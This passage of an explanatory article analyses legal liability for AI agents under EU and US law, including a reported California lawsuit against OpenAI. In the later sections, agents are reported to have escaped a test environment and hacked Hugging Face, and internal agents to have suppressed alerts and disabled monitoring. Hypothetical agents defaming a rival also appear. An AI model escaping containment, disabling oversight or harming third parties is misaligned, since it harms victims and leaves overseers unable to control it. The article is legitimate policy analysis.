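- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes or it is the defective product itself;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it, although national law may provide a remedy.

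The neighbour can therefore claim for his ceiling, and the shopkeeper can claim for her family photographs but not for the invoices. The directive gives no claim to the trade mark owner or the rival dealer, and it does not cover the cost of the extra bottles. Most of the harm from an agent that shops, writes or negotiates is financial or reputational, so the EU's strictest rule does not cover the typical case.

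Liability may also be limited for agents that give advice, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, and the Court of Justice held that the wrong tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. An operator might make the same argument about a chatbot's answer, but it would be far less convincing for an agent that turned off the heating itself.

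For losses that the directive does cover, it deals with several problems that the active-role test leaves open:

- **Several companies.** The operator that sells the agent under its own name is the manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model can be liable as the maker of a component. The victim can recover the full amount from either, and they then divide the cost between themselves. A court does not need to decide which of them had more control before it compensates the victim.
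- **Secret evidence.** If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
- **Updates.** A manufacturer usually escapes liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. This defence is not available for a defect caused by software, including updates, that remains under the manufacturer's control.

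Free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt from product liability. If the shopkeeper runs such a model at home, her neighbour probably has no product liability claim against whoever published it, and would have to sue her instead.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many will meet that deadline. The German government approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules until they are substantially updated, at which point they count as new products.

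### Fault under national law

The rival dealer has to use national law, which usually requires fault but varies considerably between countries. Germany's general provision on negligence protects a list of interests such as health and property, so someone who has lost only money or reputation needs a more specific rule. In France, a person can be liable without fault for harm done by a thing in their custody, meaning that they had its use, direction and control. That test could be relevant to agents, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a "thing".

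Proof is probably a bigger obstacle for the dealer than the choice of liability rule. The dealer must show what the operator did wrong and that this led to the false sentence, but the operator holds the logs, the instructions to the model and the test results.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with exactly this. It would not have made anyone liable who was not at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and they would have presumed a causal link in some cases. The claimant would first have had to show three things:

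1. The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm.
2. The breach had probably influenced what the system did.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal would have given the dealer some help, though perhaps less than it seems. Shopping agents are generally not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the disclosure rule would not have helped him. The presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove, and he would still have had to prove the breach. The EU has not replaced the proposal for losses outside the Product Liability Directive.

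### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, a claimant who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Negligence law can apply to everyone behind an agent. The operator may have been careless in letting it publish listings no one had read, the developer in releasing a model with a known flaw, and the shopkeeper in connecting her payment card without a spending limit. In many states the jury can divide responsibility between them by percentage, which the active-role test does not provide for.

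The tribunal in the Air Canada case used this kind of reasoning. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so it did not need to decide whether software can make promises.

Negligence has two important limits here. Courts often refuse damages to someone who has lost only money, with exceptions such as careless statements to a customer. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. This weakens a company's defence that nobody expected what its agent did. An operator may not have expected its agent to accuse this dealer of selling fakes, but it surely knows that language models sometimes make false statements about people.

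Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If they do, negligence would be close to strict liability in practice, because jurors would take every accident as a sign that someone had been careless.

Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Suppose an operator tests its agent thoroughly, and it still defames someone in one of every million emails. Under negligence, that person gets nothing from the operator if it took reasonable care. Strict liability would make the operator pay and give it a reason to consider whether some tasks are worth offering.

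### Is an agent like an employee?

An American employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer chose and supervised the employee. A German employer can generally escape this liability by proving that it took such care. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He argues that a company that was liable for its human writers and doctors but not for their AI replacements would have a reason to replace them even if the software made more mistakes. He accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unattractive.

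The incentive argument is convincing, but the comparison with employees leaves two problems. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a court would need a standard for judging software, such as what a careful human would have done. It would also have to decide who the employer is. The shopkeeper might qualify, since she set the task and the agent used her accounts. But a customer who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. If she sends the bottles by courier and the van hits a cyclist, the cyclist sues the courier company, which trains and supervises the driver. A hosted agent seems more like the courier than her own shop assistant, which would suggest treating the operator as the employer.

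### Defective products in American law

American product liability law holds sellers liable for defective products, often without proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed by its chatbots. This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information, and it should make claims over an agent's actions easier to bring than claims over its statements. As in the EU, these rules generally do not cover purely financial loss.

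The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would settle the question. It classifies AI systems as products and lets victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill's text, published by the committee as *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on developers, deployers, and unconscionable limits on liability. The law firm Leake & Andersson's summary, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, lists the grounds for suing a developer as defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed. States could still give victims stronger protection.

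### California v OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No customer was involved, so OpenAI cannot blame a user or claim a safe harbour for information a user provided. AB 316 also limits any argument that the agents acted autonomously.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI developed dangerous models without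 the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

These claims avoid two difficulties with agents. Unlike federal hacking law, they do not require intentional access. California also seems not to need a court to treat the break-in as OpenAI's own act, because it can rely on what the company itself did and said, such as how it ran its tests. In earlier nuisance cases, California courts asked whether a defendant had created or helped create the hazard, and did not require that the defendant still control it. Paint manufacturers lost such a case in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for home use decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous.

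Foreseeability is central to the state's argument. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Bonta's office alleges that the company ignored warning signs. Citing the complaint, Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about over 80 losses of control during tests but had made only 27 public.

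Earlier incidents of the same kind are usually the best evidence that a company should have expected another. But only incidents from before July can show that OpenAI should have foreseen this one, and it is unclear how many of the 80 happened before then. The complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That report may support an order about future conduct, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July.

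OpenAI has so far responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability.

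The point about other labs may help OpenAI answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but it makes it harder to call the risk unforeseeable. Common practice also does not settle what reasonable care requires. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

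California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the penalties would come to $400,000, but if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading safety statement, they could be enormous. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

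A public interest law group had already sued OpenAI in September on the simpler theory that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If that case reaches a judgment, it may do more than California's to clarify who is legally treated as having committed an agent's acts.

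Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT's conversations with users relies on more of the traditional claims. The lawsuit's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct.

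### The Senate proposals

On 1 October Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Reports differ on whether they have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says they have, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentions only plans to introduce it. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the legislation.

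Reports also differ on how careless a company would have to be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a lower threshold for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions. Almost any developer of an advanced model knows that it can hack, so liability under that version would depend on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Criminal punishment for what amounts to ordinary negligence would also be unusual.

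According to the same report, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Roll Call's version requires the person deploying the agent to be reckless, which is easier to apply because software is not reckless in the legal sense. Either version would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or at least extend its penalties, but neither would help the rival perfume dealer.

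Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws could be of limited use because lawmakers wrote their intent requirement for human offenders. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims. According to LaCasse, he also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Strict liability would address Hawthorne's concern for the worst injuries, and negligence would still apply to the rest.

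Other proposals are less developed. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In June Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and rules to make them act like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Such rules would help a shopkeeper whose agent bought overpriced advertising for a commission, but an agent loyal to her might still defame her rival. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

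Most Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China, and the White House has preferred voluntary commitments. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### A shield in return for managing risk

Some proposals would instead give AI companies a new safe harbour. Bassini and Palumbo want to extend the DSA's duties and liability protection to generative AI. They argue in Verfassungsblog that the protection would avoid strict liability for content that comes out of a "black box", be particularly useful to small and medium-sized firms, and suit Europe's aim of becoming more competitive.

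In return, companies would have to manage their risks. Bassini and Palumbo stress safeguards in the finished product as well as in the model, such as warnings, output filters and a way to interrupt the service in a dangerous situation. Large services would also have to assess systemic risks, and people could report illegal outputs through a notice-and-action procedure.

The bargain has several advantages. With a clear list of duties, operators would know in advance what they have to do, rather than finding out years later through a negligence case. A limit on liability would ease the worry, which TCI Law raised after the Munich judgment, that operators will block all negative statements about companies. A duty to manage risks would also apply before anyone was hurt, and would not depend on a victim having the money and patience to sue.

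The argument from unpredictability is weaker than it looks, though. In most countries a claimant seeking damages for an agent's statements would have to prove fault rather than rely on strict liability, so an operator that had taken reasonable care already has a defence. A safe harbour would most help operators that had met its listed duties but were careless in some other way. An output can also be foreseeable even if nobody can explain how the model produced it. A company can count its agent's mistakes, and it can insure against them or offer fewer risky tasks, none of which the rival dealer can do.

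Protecting small firms is a better reason for some kind of help, since one large judgment could bankrupt a start-up. But the DSA puts its heaviest duties on the largest services and exempts small firms from many others, so a small operator might get the safe harbour with few duties in return, even though its agent can send the same false email as a large company's. The Product Liability Directive protects small firms without limiting the victim's claim. A manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation for a defective component from the small software company that supplied it, but the injured person can still sue either company.

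Bassini and Palumbo also wrote about illegal content. Their liability shield would work for a listing or an email, but it is hard to see how notice and action would help after an agent has made a purchase or deleted a folder.

In the US, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, comes closest to a compliance-based safe harbour. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and its specification, explain its limitations to the professional, and keep this information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

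The bill's rationale is that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits can check its work and remains answerable to the client. This makes some sense for a lawyer reading a draft contract, but much less for an agent whose user has delegated the checking too. The bill would not apply to the shopkeeper anyway. Its conditions also reward disclosure more than care. A developer could meet them by accurately describing a dangerous behaviour of its model without fixing it, at least until the developer's conduct became reckless.

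ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group that Carson heads, recommends investigating how to combine different approaches to liability for agents. One combination would treat compliance as evidence rather than immunity. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court already presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Lawmakers could add the opposite presumption for fault-based claims. An operator that had set spending limits, kept its logs and checked accusations before sending them would be presumed to have been careful unless the rival dealer proved otherwise.
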